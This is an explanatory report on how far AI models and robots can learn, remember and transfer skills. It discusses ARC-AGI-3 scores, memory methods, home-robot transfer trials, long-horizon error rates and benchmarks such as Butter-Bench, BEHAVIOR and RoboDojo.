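The adapted setup gives the model no information about the games. It only lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, as every human player could. So The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems only half right to treat the adapted score as flattering because it depends on a harness, the software around a model. Memory also made more difference than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with its earlier reasoning kept and its effort set to "none", against 62.7 per cent in the standard setup at maximum effort.

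A better reason for caution is that developers can prepare for a type of test without seeing the test itself, for example by generating thousands of similar games and training a model on them. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its older puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning without having been told it. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful, but the published scores don't rule it out.

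The games are also simpler than a laboratory. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing moves until the player does, and every game has a definite end. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, and Gary Marcus agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robustly it will be able to model new situations. GPT-6 Astra's best run also cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it.

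Even so, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games with less trial and error than most people. It is now hard to defend the idea that language models can only repeat what they absorbed in training.

### Four ways to remember

Most of these games take a person only a few minutes, and a model's notes last only until the game ends. A genetics student, by contrast, has to use in December what she learned in September. A model can keep information that long in several ways, but each has its own weakness.

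The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window, the text and images that a model can take in at once. The largest windows now hold around a million tokens, enough for a term of 36 lectures, which comes to about 250,000 words. Practical classes would not fit if a model uses 300 tokens for each second of video, since one hour at the laboratory bench would then take up more than a million.

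A model can instead write notes and reread them later. Notes are compact, but the model has to decide what will matter before it sees the exam. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with its own notes and 99.9 per cent with its reasoning kept, which suggests that a good note-taker can leave out a lot.

Retrieval means storing everything outside the model and searching it when needed. This avoids choosing in advance what to keep, but the model has to detect when there is something to look up. If a tutor corrected a mistake in week five, the correction helps in week twelve only if something in that week's work prompts the model to search for it.

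The remaining option is to train the model further, which changes its weights (another word for parameters). This is the closest equivalent to human learning, since the model can then use the new knowledge without a search. But the same weights also hold everything else the model has learned, so training on new material can make it lose older skills if engineers don't protect them by mixing in old examples or limiting which weights can change. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

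Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much old knowledge a model can lose when it learns new facts. They taught a small language model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could previously answer. When they let all the weights change, its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71 per cent. Their own method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and changes only the few most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its old score fell by 11 per cent. This is a big improvement, but a loss of that size with every course would still be a problem over many courses.

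Robot developers mostly avoid the problem by having engineers manage the learning. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on the recordings from all its specialist robots together, so that learning one skill could not overwrite another. Showing Generalist's GEN-1.5 a demonstration does not change the model's weights. Neither method lets a robot improve steadily at pipetting on its own from September to December while keeping its earlier skills.

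### Whether notes are enough

Many AI researchers think a model may never need to change its weights during use, because good enough notes and retrieval would do the same job. The best evidence for this view is ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra got almost every point with fixed weights, just by keeping a record of its own reasoning.

A much smaller system supports the same conclusion. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an open model that ran on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and some reusable code in files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. However, its designers built it for these contests, so part of that score reflects their ideas about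 how to approach such games. Such help can be narrow. ARC Prize found that one purpose-built setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

People rely on records too. Doctors look up doses, and nobody considers them less competent for it. Whether a model has knowledge of a course in its weights may matter little in practice if it can read its whole file on that course in a few seconds before every answer.

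The argument against relying on notes is that they record conclusions, while much of what a course teaches is skill. By the end of a term, a good student can see at a glance which method suits a problem, but she couldn't write down how she does it. A model that needs notes for this has to work through them every time, and the file keeps growing. The problem is worse for manual skills. A robot can write "press more lightly" after tearing the jelly on a plate, but its policy still has to turn those words into the right force, which it can't do if it has never learned to press that lightly.

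An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would write a term's worth of new material, such as the genetics of an invented organism, with weekly problems and corrections from a tutor. One copy of a model would start each week with no memory of the course, a second would keep notes and search them, and a third would update its weights. All three would take the same final exam as a class of students, with questions that combined material from weeks three and nine. They would then retake exams in other subjects that they had passed before the course. If the second copy did as well as the students and the third copy, notes would be enough for written work.

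The same comparison for handwork would need two identical robots to practise spreading bacteria on plates for a month. One would rely only on its notes, while the other would have a policy that changed as it practised. If the note-taking robot tore the jelly as often at the end of the month as at the start, it would have failed to learn a skill that biology students usually pick up in a few afternoons.

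## Experiments with robots in places they have not seen

Roboticists use "transfer" to mean success with objects, places or tasks that the training data did not include. Similarly, a student who has learned to spread bacteria in one teaching laboratory can do it in another without being taught again, even if the benches are higher and the burners are on the other side.

Most robot videos don't show transfer, the ability to apply a skill in new situations. The research group Epoch AI says engineers have usually fine-tuned the robot (trained it further) for a specific task and setting, and advises against assuming transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it. Companies often call a result "zero-shot", meaning the robot wasn't trained on the case being tested. The room, the object, the task or the robot's own body could be new, so the term means little until we know which. For example, a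 robot that can handle an unfamiliar sofa may fail with an unfamiliar appliance.

### New kitchens and bedrooms

By April 2025 Physical Intelligence had robots that could fold laundry and clear a table. The company's paper *π0.5* (2025) argues that doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting is harder than such feats. The company tested the π0.5 model, a forerunner of π0.7, on wheeled robots with two arms, in the kitchens and bedrooms of three homes that were not in its training data. A person gave a general order, such as putting the dishes in the sink, and the model chose the smaller steps itself. The robots did a good part of the work and recovered from some of their own mistakes. Earlier models of this type had achieved almost nothing in an unfamiliar kitchen.

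The team gave credit for partial progress. On a scale like this, a robot that puts three of four plates in the sink scores 75 per cent, which overstates its success if the owner wanted the whole table cleared.

Only about 400 hours of the training data came from wheeled robots doing housework. The rest came from fixed robot arms in other homes, other types of robot in laboratories, pictures and text from the web, and spoken instructions from people guiding a robot through a chore step by step. To see which sources mattered, the researchers retrained the model several times, leaving out one source each time. The model did much worse at the chores without the recordings from other robots, and also without the spoken instructions. Without the web data, it did the chores about as well but had more trouble picking out kinds of object it had never handled.

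These results suggest that robots learn how to move mainly from other robots' data, and learn what unfamiliar things are from web data. But leaving out a source also reduces the total amount of data, which may explain part of each drop.

The variety of homes in the training data mattered too. After training in about 100 homes, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new one as a model trained on data from the test home. If this holds more widely, a company could sell a robot without sending engineers to record data in every customer's home.

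A year later Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen. They wrote 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions for tidying, opening furniture or wiping up spills. The messy rooms offered many possible jobs, so a robot that ignored its instructions and tidied whatever was nearest would have scored badly. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor, π0.6. But the score counts each instruction separately, so it does not show how often the robot completed a whole sequence.

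### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran a larger and stricter test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. Figure had trained earlier versions of Helix on data from the places where the robots would work (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*), but for Helix 2.5 it collected no data in the test homes.

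腾讯科技 points out that most research on transfer uses arms fixed to a table, or wheeled robots that need open floor. In these homes, the robot had to fit its whole body into the gaps between furniture. To make a bed, it had to pull up one corner of the duvet, then walk round to the other side and pull up the opposite corner.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post by 박정환 on a Korean forum for AI developers, details the rules. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding before the test. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores, and a person reviewed its findings. The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home. Before each trial, someone scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, put the towels down without trying to control how they creased, or messed up the bed.

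A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the entire chore. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure.

| Chore | The robot had to | Time limit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
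| Bed | Place two pillows, pull up both corners of the duvet and spread it flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| **Total** | | | **35 of 420 (8%)** | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

The two networks differed only in the pretraining on Index, Figure's recordings of human activity.

Accounts of the experiment differ slightly on the weaker network's success rate. Fox gives 8 per cent, while Figure's own write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, gives 9 per cent in the text and 8 per cent in a chart. The chart's counts show that 8 per cent is correct, because 35 out of 420 is 8.3 per cent. The rounding has a larger effect on the size of the improvement. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports a rise of 522 per cent, which is the increase from 9 to 56, but the increase from 35 successes to 237 is 577 per cent.

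The robot had been trained on the chores but had not seen the homes or the objects. Figure fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, using data from other places. The engineers kept each version the same through all 30 homes and did not use results from those homes to choose it. This is a fair test of transfer to a new place, but it does not test whether one version could do all three chores, or whether any version could do a chore it was not trained on, such as loading a dishwasher.

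Index also contained the chores, though none of them made up more than 1.90 per cent of it, according to 爱范儿. The dataset grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, so even a share that small could include a lot of towel folding recordings.

### How certain the 56 per cent is

If the 420 trials were independent, the usual formula for the uncertainty in a success rate would apply:

standard error = √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) ≈ 0.024

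Roughly two standard errors on either side gives a 95 per cent range of 52 to 61 per cent.

But trials in the same home are not independent. There were 14 in each home on average, and a narrow gap beside one bed could spoil every attempt to make it. The fifth failure in that bedroom would add very little to what the engineers had learned from the first. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

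1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per home, and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different homes) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.1, the 420 trials would be equivalent to about 183 independent ones, and the range would widen to between 49 and 64 per cent. If ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to only about 86, and the range would be 46 to 67 per cent.

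The true value of ρ must be below 1, because the robot succeeded at least once in every home and still failed 183 times overall. Even so, a sample of 30 homes is much less informative about its success rate in other homes than a sample of 420 would be. The comparison between the two networks is far more reliable, because chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 35 successes and 237, even with a high ρ.

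The calculation also assumes that other homes resemble these. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园, 2026) calls the test impressive but says the rentals still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the rentals, which is better evidence than a short edited clip but does not show how the robot would perform in a home with pets, small children or laundry on the stairs.

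### Is that transfer?

Two of Figure's rivals immediately criticised the result. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. His point is reasonable, since a home robot may handle glass or work near children, and an owner can't leave it unattended if it fails almost half the time.

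Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, went further and argued that the figures prove imitation learning cannot generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time. That standard seems too strict. Helix 2.5 succeeded almost seven times as often as the weaker network in homes that neither had seen, although both had the same training data for the chores, so something useful evidently carried over from Index.

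A better way to measure transfer is to compare a robot's results in new places with its results in a familiar one. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 comes close, since the older model did about as well at a single familiar site as Helix 2.5 did in new places. This suggests that many of the failures came from the difficulty of the chores. Running Helix 2.5 in a home where it had practised would be a more direct check. If it still succeeded only 60 per cent of the time there, unfamiliar rooms would not be its main problem.

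The toy results support the same conclusion. A robot that put away each toy 94 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would clear a set of 14 in about 42 per cent of trials, close to the 40 per cent that Figure measured.

### Two claims of 99 per cent

Other companies report much higher success rates, though on different kinds of test. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes Generalist's claim that GEN-1 has reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills. The model averaged a 99 per cent success rate after about an hour of robot data per task. Generalist also says that the robot can improvise when something disrupts its work.

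An hour is very little training data, so this is strong evidence that GEN-1 learns manual jobs quickly. That might be enough for a factory that needs to fold one kind of box for the next six months. But the average covers only tasks the robot had trained on, so it can't be compared with results for new tasks. It is also a poor predictor of how well the robot would work in a house it has not seen.

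Confirming a 99 per cent success rate takes many trials. A robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A tester therefore needs to see about 300 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a robot is at least this reliable. Twenty perfect runs on video are consistent with a robot that fails one time in ten.

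Sunday Robotics reports that its ACT-2 model, working on its own, succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1 per cent) to fold a single garment. 极客公园 warns against comparing this result directly with Figure's, because Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket.

If each towel were an independent trial, Helix 2.5's 62 per cent success rate for four towels would correspond to about 89 per cent for each (0.89^4 ≈ 0.63). That would narrow the gap with Sunday's robot from 37 points to about 10. Sunday's robot still looks considerably more reliable at folding, although folding a towel is a different task from folding a shirt, and Figure's trials all took place in unfamiliar homes.

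### Comparing robots fairly

A small test can easily make one robot look better than another when it isn't. Suppose two robots each succeed half the time. If engineers run each robot ten times, one will beat the other by at least 30 percentage points in about a quarter of comparisons, just by chance. With 50 runs each, this would happen less than once in 200 comparisons.

In *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a policy that had first learned many tasks would then learn a particular one better than a policy trained on that task alone. "Large behavior model" is the institute's name for a robot foundation model. The researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

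The operators in the real trials did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and the order was random. Otherwise, an operator who hoped the new model would win might place a cup slightly more helpfully, or count a plate left half on the rack as a success. The team also matched the starting positions between policies and published the statistical uncertainty with each result.

After fine-tuning, the pretrained policies were generally more successful than the single-task ones, needed only a fraction of the data to learn a new task, and performed better when conditions changed. Without fine-tuning, the results were mixed. The experiment therefore supports pretraining as a way to learn new tasks faster, but gives much less support to the idea that a robot can do them without further training. Toyota's robots were pairs of arms at fixed stations, which made conditions much easier to control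 than they would be in 30 homes.

Whereas Toyota tested its own models, RoboArena, a project that began in 2025, spreads the testing across seven academic institutions that all use the same type of robot arm. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings. They run two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, then record which did better. The project used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven policies, much as a chess federation ranks players from game results.

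Letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it hard for a developer to prepare for them. It also evens out the effects of details that can change a robot's success rate, such as the wording of an instruction, the arm's starting position or a partly blocked camera. The blind comparisons offer some protection against bias, which is useful because Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's lead researchers, also works on Physical Intelligence's models.

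However, a ranking does not show whether the best policy is good enough to use, and this one tested arms on tables, which do not have to move around furniture such as a bed. The published ranking also predates Helix 2.5, GEN-1 and ACT-2. The success rates for these models, and for π0.7, come from the companies that built them.

### New tasks and new arms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 not just in new rooms but on tasks for which they had collected no robot data. Some were short, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 could often do these from an instruction alone.

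The robot had more difficulty with longer tasks. Without coaching, when the engineers told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better with coaching, but then a person was supplying the plan.

The company then searched the training data at length for anything that could have taught π0.7 about air fryers. Ai and colleagues found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some further examples in a public dataset from a different type of arm. None closely resembled what the robot did in the test. The model probably combined these examples with what it had learned from the web and from handling other containers.

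An experiment with the training data supports this explanation. The researchers trained one version of the model without the fifth of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions lost the same amount of data, so quantity could not explain any difference between them, whereas it could with π0.5. The version without the most varied data did clearly worse on the new short tasks.

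π0.7 could also do the opposite of what it had practised. In its training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The team told it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Older models tended to ignore such an order and follow their habit, but π0.7 largely obeyed. Asked to move food from a microwave to a fridge after seeing only the reverse, it needed generated pictures of the goal to succeed. A laboratory robot would need this ability whenever a procedure differed from the usual one by a single step.

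The most precise comparison with people comes from π0.7's shirt-folding test on unfamiliar arms. The ten human operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote-control practice, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80 per cent. The model also changed its technique. On the small arms that supplied the training data, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the large arms π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the position of those arms better.

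This is impressive transfer, but it does not mean that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person. The operators had to use a machine that is hard to control, and any of them could have folded the shirt by hand in a few seconds. They would probably have improved after an afternoon with the new arms, while π0.7 would have needed more training to improve.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Even the lower range may overstate its ability to generalise, since the training data may include skills related to the new tasks. As a precaution, Ai and colleagues excluded from training any recordings of the robot's own attempts at the transfer tests.

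They accept that the model may mostly be recombining skills it already has, and argue that this is what generalising means. That is partly fair, because a student who uses a new microscope also relies on her experience with old ones, but she can apply her experience more widely than the robot can. If the university moved her practical class to another building, today's best robots could often carry on there with a job they already knew. If the new room had a centrifuge that neither of them had used, she could read the instructions and start, while the robot would probably need someone to talk it through the steps.

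## Experiments on planning long physical tasks

Loading a centrifuge takes only a few steps, but a full laboratory practical can take fifty. Roboticists call a task with many dependent steps, like the practical, a long-horizon task. An early mistake can spoil the rest, so the task can be hard even for a robot that does each step well in isolation.

### How small errors add up

If errors are independent, a robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time but can't repair a mistake would finish the earlier 20-step laboratory exercise about 82 per cent of the time and a 50-step task about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50). To finish the 50-step task 95 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time (0.95^(1/50)), or make about one mistake in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred.

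The robot can also get there by repairing its mistakes. If it slips on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those slips, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If a robot slips on one step in a hundred but repairs nine out of ten slips, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error. The robot then completes a 50-step task 95 per cent of the time, even though it slips as often as before.

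The robot has to notice a slip before it can repair it. If it notices 80 per cent of its slips and repairs 90 per cent of those, it repairs only 72 per cent overall, and its chance of completing 50 steps falls to 87 per cent.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, measured repair rates on a real robot that makes filter coffee in about four minutes. When the robot failed at either of two steps with the filter and simply tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at the first step and 8 of 100 at the second. Adding a small network that adjusts the next movement according to what the robot has just done raised these successes to 94 and 82. In the 50-step example, raising the repair rate for every slip from 14 to 94 per cent would raise the robot's overall success from 65 to 97 per cent.

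Real tasks are more complicated than the formula. Some errors cannot be undone, such as spilling a reagent. A step can also succeed but leave the robot unable to complete a later one, as when it recovers its grip on an object but holds it at an angle that makes it impossible to put down. And errors may all come from one step. A task with 49 perfect steps and one that works 60 per cent of the time succeeds about as often as a task with 50 steps that each work 99 per cent of the time, but engineers need to fix only one step in the first task.

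### Delivering butter in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real-world settings, studied how well language models could direct a robot that didn't have to handle objects. The experiment, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), used a small wheeled robot with no arms. Standard software mapped the surroundings and avoided obstacles. The language model chose actions such as driving a certain distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or messaging someone.

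Each model tried each of six tasks five times. For comparison, three people steered the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
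| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stretches of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models overall, with 40 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for people. With only five attempts per task, the order of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance.

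Many of the mistakes were spatial. The models tended to pick points in a straight line towards the target, even when walls were in the way. Some successes on the long route came by luck, when the robot drifted round the corner after repeated failures. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to get a better view of the packages, overshot, turned back too far and gave up, writing "I'm lost! Time to go back to base and get my bearings".

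Other failures occurred in dealing with people. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. One of the three human operators also failed the waiting task, so it was harder than it looks, but all three noticed that the customer had gone.

Companies have since replaced all six models. In 2026, Google DeepMind released two more versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, its series of models for directing robots. According to Google DeepMind (2026), version 1.6 was better at pointing, counting and detecting success. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that the later version, ER 2, can direct tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

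Keeping track of progress remains difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a test of whether the model could tell from video how much of a task was complete, in five bands from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent. It was right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. It did much better at spotting a key moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy. Its average timing error was just under a second, which in a laboratory is long enough to pour past the line on a flask.

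### A hundred simulated chores

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), run from Stanford University, is the largest contest for long household tasks. A two-armed robot on wheels has to complete 100 tasks in seven simulated homes. Entrants can train on 20,000 recordings (1,950 hours) of people doing the tasks by remote control. The operators took just under six minutes per task on average, and the robot gets one and a half times as long as they did.

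A run that meets every goal scores 1. Otherwise its "Q-score" is the fraction of the goals that the robot met.

The 2025 contest had 50 tasks. The longest averaged 14 minutes, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry. That entry completed 12.4 per cent of its runs on the hidden test and had a Q-score of 0.26, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). A year later, the second-placed team completed 41.2 per cent and scored 0.615, He, Ye and colleagues report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026). The Shanghai team's results were slightly higher, at 45.4 per cent and 0.641, in its own evaluation on the public version of the tasks.

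He and colleagues' two figures imply that their robot still met about a third of the goals in the runs it failed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) divides the tasks into 413 stages, or about four per task, such as opening the fridge. If all the stages were equally hard, an overall success rate of 41 per cent would correspond to about 80 per cent per stage, far below 99.9 per cent.

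General language models perform nearly as well. He and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra studied the recordings, wrote itself notes and completed 37 per cent of the 100 tasks. It had one attempt at each, so its true success rate could plausibly be between about 28 and 46 per cent. Preparation and the attempt together took more than 400 minutes per task.

RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, mostly for robot arms at a table, gives comparable results on shorter jobs and also reports both full successes and a score with partial credit. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an entry that combined Astra with a learned policy, completed 49.2 per cent of the runs and scored 57.1 with partial credit. Working alone with ten times the usual number of steps, Astra completed 81.9 per cent. Astra could therefore correct most of the failures at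 the normal limit if it had more attempts.

More attempts can't fix the remaining failures. Astra wrongly classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image. In another run, it knocked over a cup, set it upright and kept pouring, although the liquid had already spilled onto the table. It also hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then pulled them off when it went back to adjust one earcup.

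### When the room does not wait

A simulator stops while the model computes. On RoboDojo, where the normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. The October rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allow up to ten minutes for a single response and almost 11 hours for one attempt at the longest task. A student deciding whether to turn off a Bunsen burner would not be allowed ten minutes.

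Simulated tasks can also have lenient goals. BEHAVIOR's bacon task ends in success as soon as the robot has cooked all the bacon and the fridge is open. The robot doesn't have to turn off the stove, and burnt bacon still counts as cooked.

To see what difference time makes, the researchers testing Astra built a simulated flat where the clock keeps running. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the egg had charred by the time the burner was off. It opened the fridge to put away some milk, then moved on to the fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. Another time, the sink overflowed while Astra kept pushing at a tap that needed to be turned. These single episodes don't establish a failure rate, but a home robot would have to avoid all of these mistakes.

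The same team also ran Astra on eight real robots, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, 9 of 23 attempts to navigate to a target and 0 of 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a humanoid, a single trial took over an hour, and the model spent about 90 per cent of that time reasoning. Two attempts by another robot to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated. Extra attempts on a real robot wear out the machine and require a person to stand by the emergency stop, so Astra's 81.9 per cent in simulation is a poor guide to its performance in a real room.

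Some results from the real robots were good. When a two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase and the gripper blocked its view, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening. Human operators rarely do this in recordings because they can see the scene directly, so a policy trained on the recordings has little chance to learn it.

### A run of 61 actions

In January 2026 Figure released a video of a humanoid unloading a dishwasher, stacking the dishes in cabinets, then reloading the machine and starting it. The robot carried out 61 actions in four minutes with no resets or human help. With its hands full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure believed this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed by itself.

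One success shows that the system can do the whole sequence in that kitchen. If it was also the robot's only attempt, we could fairly confidently rule out an overall success rate below 5 per cent, because a robot that unreliable would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding first time. If the 61 actions were independent and equally reliable, a 5 per cent overall rate would mean about 95 per cent per action.

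But Figure does not say how many attempts it made. A robot that got each action right 95 per cent of the time would complete all 61 actions about once in 23 tries. At four minutes a try, a film crew could record a successful run in an afternoon. At 99 per cent per action, the robot would succeed more than half the time. The video is equally consistent with both rates, so a prospective owner cannot judge from it how reliable the robot is.

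Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* has the same limitation. In the video, two humanoids tidy a bedroom and make the bed together in under two minutes without exchanging messages. When Figure later counted every attempt in its 30 rented homes, a single robot with a newer model made the bed 67 per cent of the time.

### The planner or the hands

A robot succeeds only if its planner makes the right choices and its policy can carry them out. Suppose the planner gets a whole task right 80 per cent of the time, and the policy can complete a correct plan 30 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the robot succeeds in 24 per cent of its runs. A perfect planner would raise this to 30 per cent and a perfect policy would raise it to 80 per cent, so engineers gain most by improving the weaker part.

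In Butter-Bench, the planner was the weaker part because the robot had almost no physical work to do. Putting a person in charge of the same robot raised its success rate from at most 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Sharrock and colleagues still thought that most robots at the time were limited by their hands. They noted that Figure used a fairly small language model as its planner, which suggested that folding clothes and unloading dishwashers did not yet require a more capable one.

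The RoboDojo experiments support them. The researchers used the same policy throughout, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with extra training on the benchmark, and varied how Astra used it.

| Who does what | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The policy works alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets the next subgoal and the policy carries it out | 5.8% |
| Astra controls the arms without the policy | 15.6% |
| Astra reviews the policy's movements, four at a time, and can change them | 25.8% |
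| Astra reviews them two at a time, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% |

A far more capable planner made no useful difference when it could only tell the policy what to do next. The policy could not do most of the steps, or perhaps did not follow unfamiliar instructions. Astra helped once it could correct the policy's movements, which involves both planning and motor control. The best arrangement used about seven times as many tokens as the one above it in the table.

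Larchenko and colleagues found much the same in BEHAVIOR. A language model monitored their policy and called in Astra for a short rescue whenever the policy got stuck, but they found no improvement that they could attribute to the rescues. On two assembly tasks, one of which was attaching a camera to a tripod, the robot scored zero in all eight attempts. After each rescue, control returned to a policy that could not do the part of the task that required precision.

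Their failure records also point to the hands as a problem. On ten tasks they reviewed in both years, failures from doing things in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13 to 7. Poor dexterity caused roughly 30 failures each year, and about half of all failures in 2026. Dexterity failures did not fall partly because a robot that gets through the early steps reaches more of the difficult handling later.

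On 14 tasks that the policy did badly, Astra took control for the whole run and raised the average Q-score from 0.108 to 0.639. This gain is hard to attribute to the planner alone, because a conventional controller now moved the arms to positions that Astra had measured from depth images. Astra had also practised each task beforehand, and Larchenko and colleagues chose the 14 tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in trials.

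A better planner does help when the policy can already carry out the steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested one action model with each of two planners. The specialised planner, ER 1.5, beat the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash in every category, with the largest margin in task planning. On Butter-Bench, ER 1.5 scored 27 per cent and lost to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two results are compatible, since specialised training may improve a small model without making it as good as a larger one.

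A human planner can have the same effect. In the air fryer experiment, π0.7 did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Hansen and Xu tried the reverse, having a person operate the robot by remote control and follow the planner's instructions. ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 in this test, as it did with real and simulated action models, so the older version had evidently failed some tasks because of planning mistakes, even though the robot could have carried them out.

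In the Shanghai team's BEHAVIOR tests, adding a planner to an already fairly good policy raised full successes from 40.6 to 45.4 per cent. The planner diagnosed failures and adjusted the policy's next movements. The gain is useful, but more than half the runs still failed.

For now, dexterity limits these robots more than planning does, and the best planners are too slow to compensate for poor dexterity. Astra's runs in BEHAVIOR took about 17 times as long as the same movements would in real time, and each cost tens of dollars. Larchenko and colleagues suggest using Astra as a teacher instead. When they cut the policy's failures into recovery tasks of 15 to 30 seconds, such as picking up a dropped object, Astra solved every one they tried. Recordings of those recoveries could be used to train a faster policy to do the same, though the team ran out of time to test this.

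## Laboratory, clinical and workshop skills

Practical courses in science, medicine and engineering demand more precision than most household chores, and many mistakes, such as cutting an artery, can't be undone. The evidence on these skills comes mostly from single cases, and in each one the robot's performance depended heavily on what people had prepared for it.

### The mobile robotic chemist

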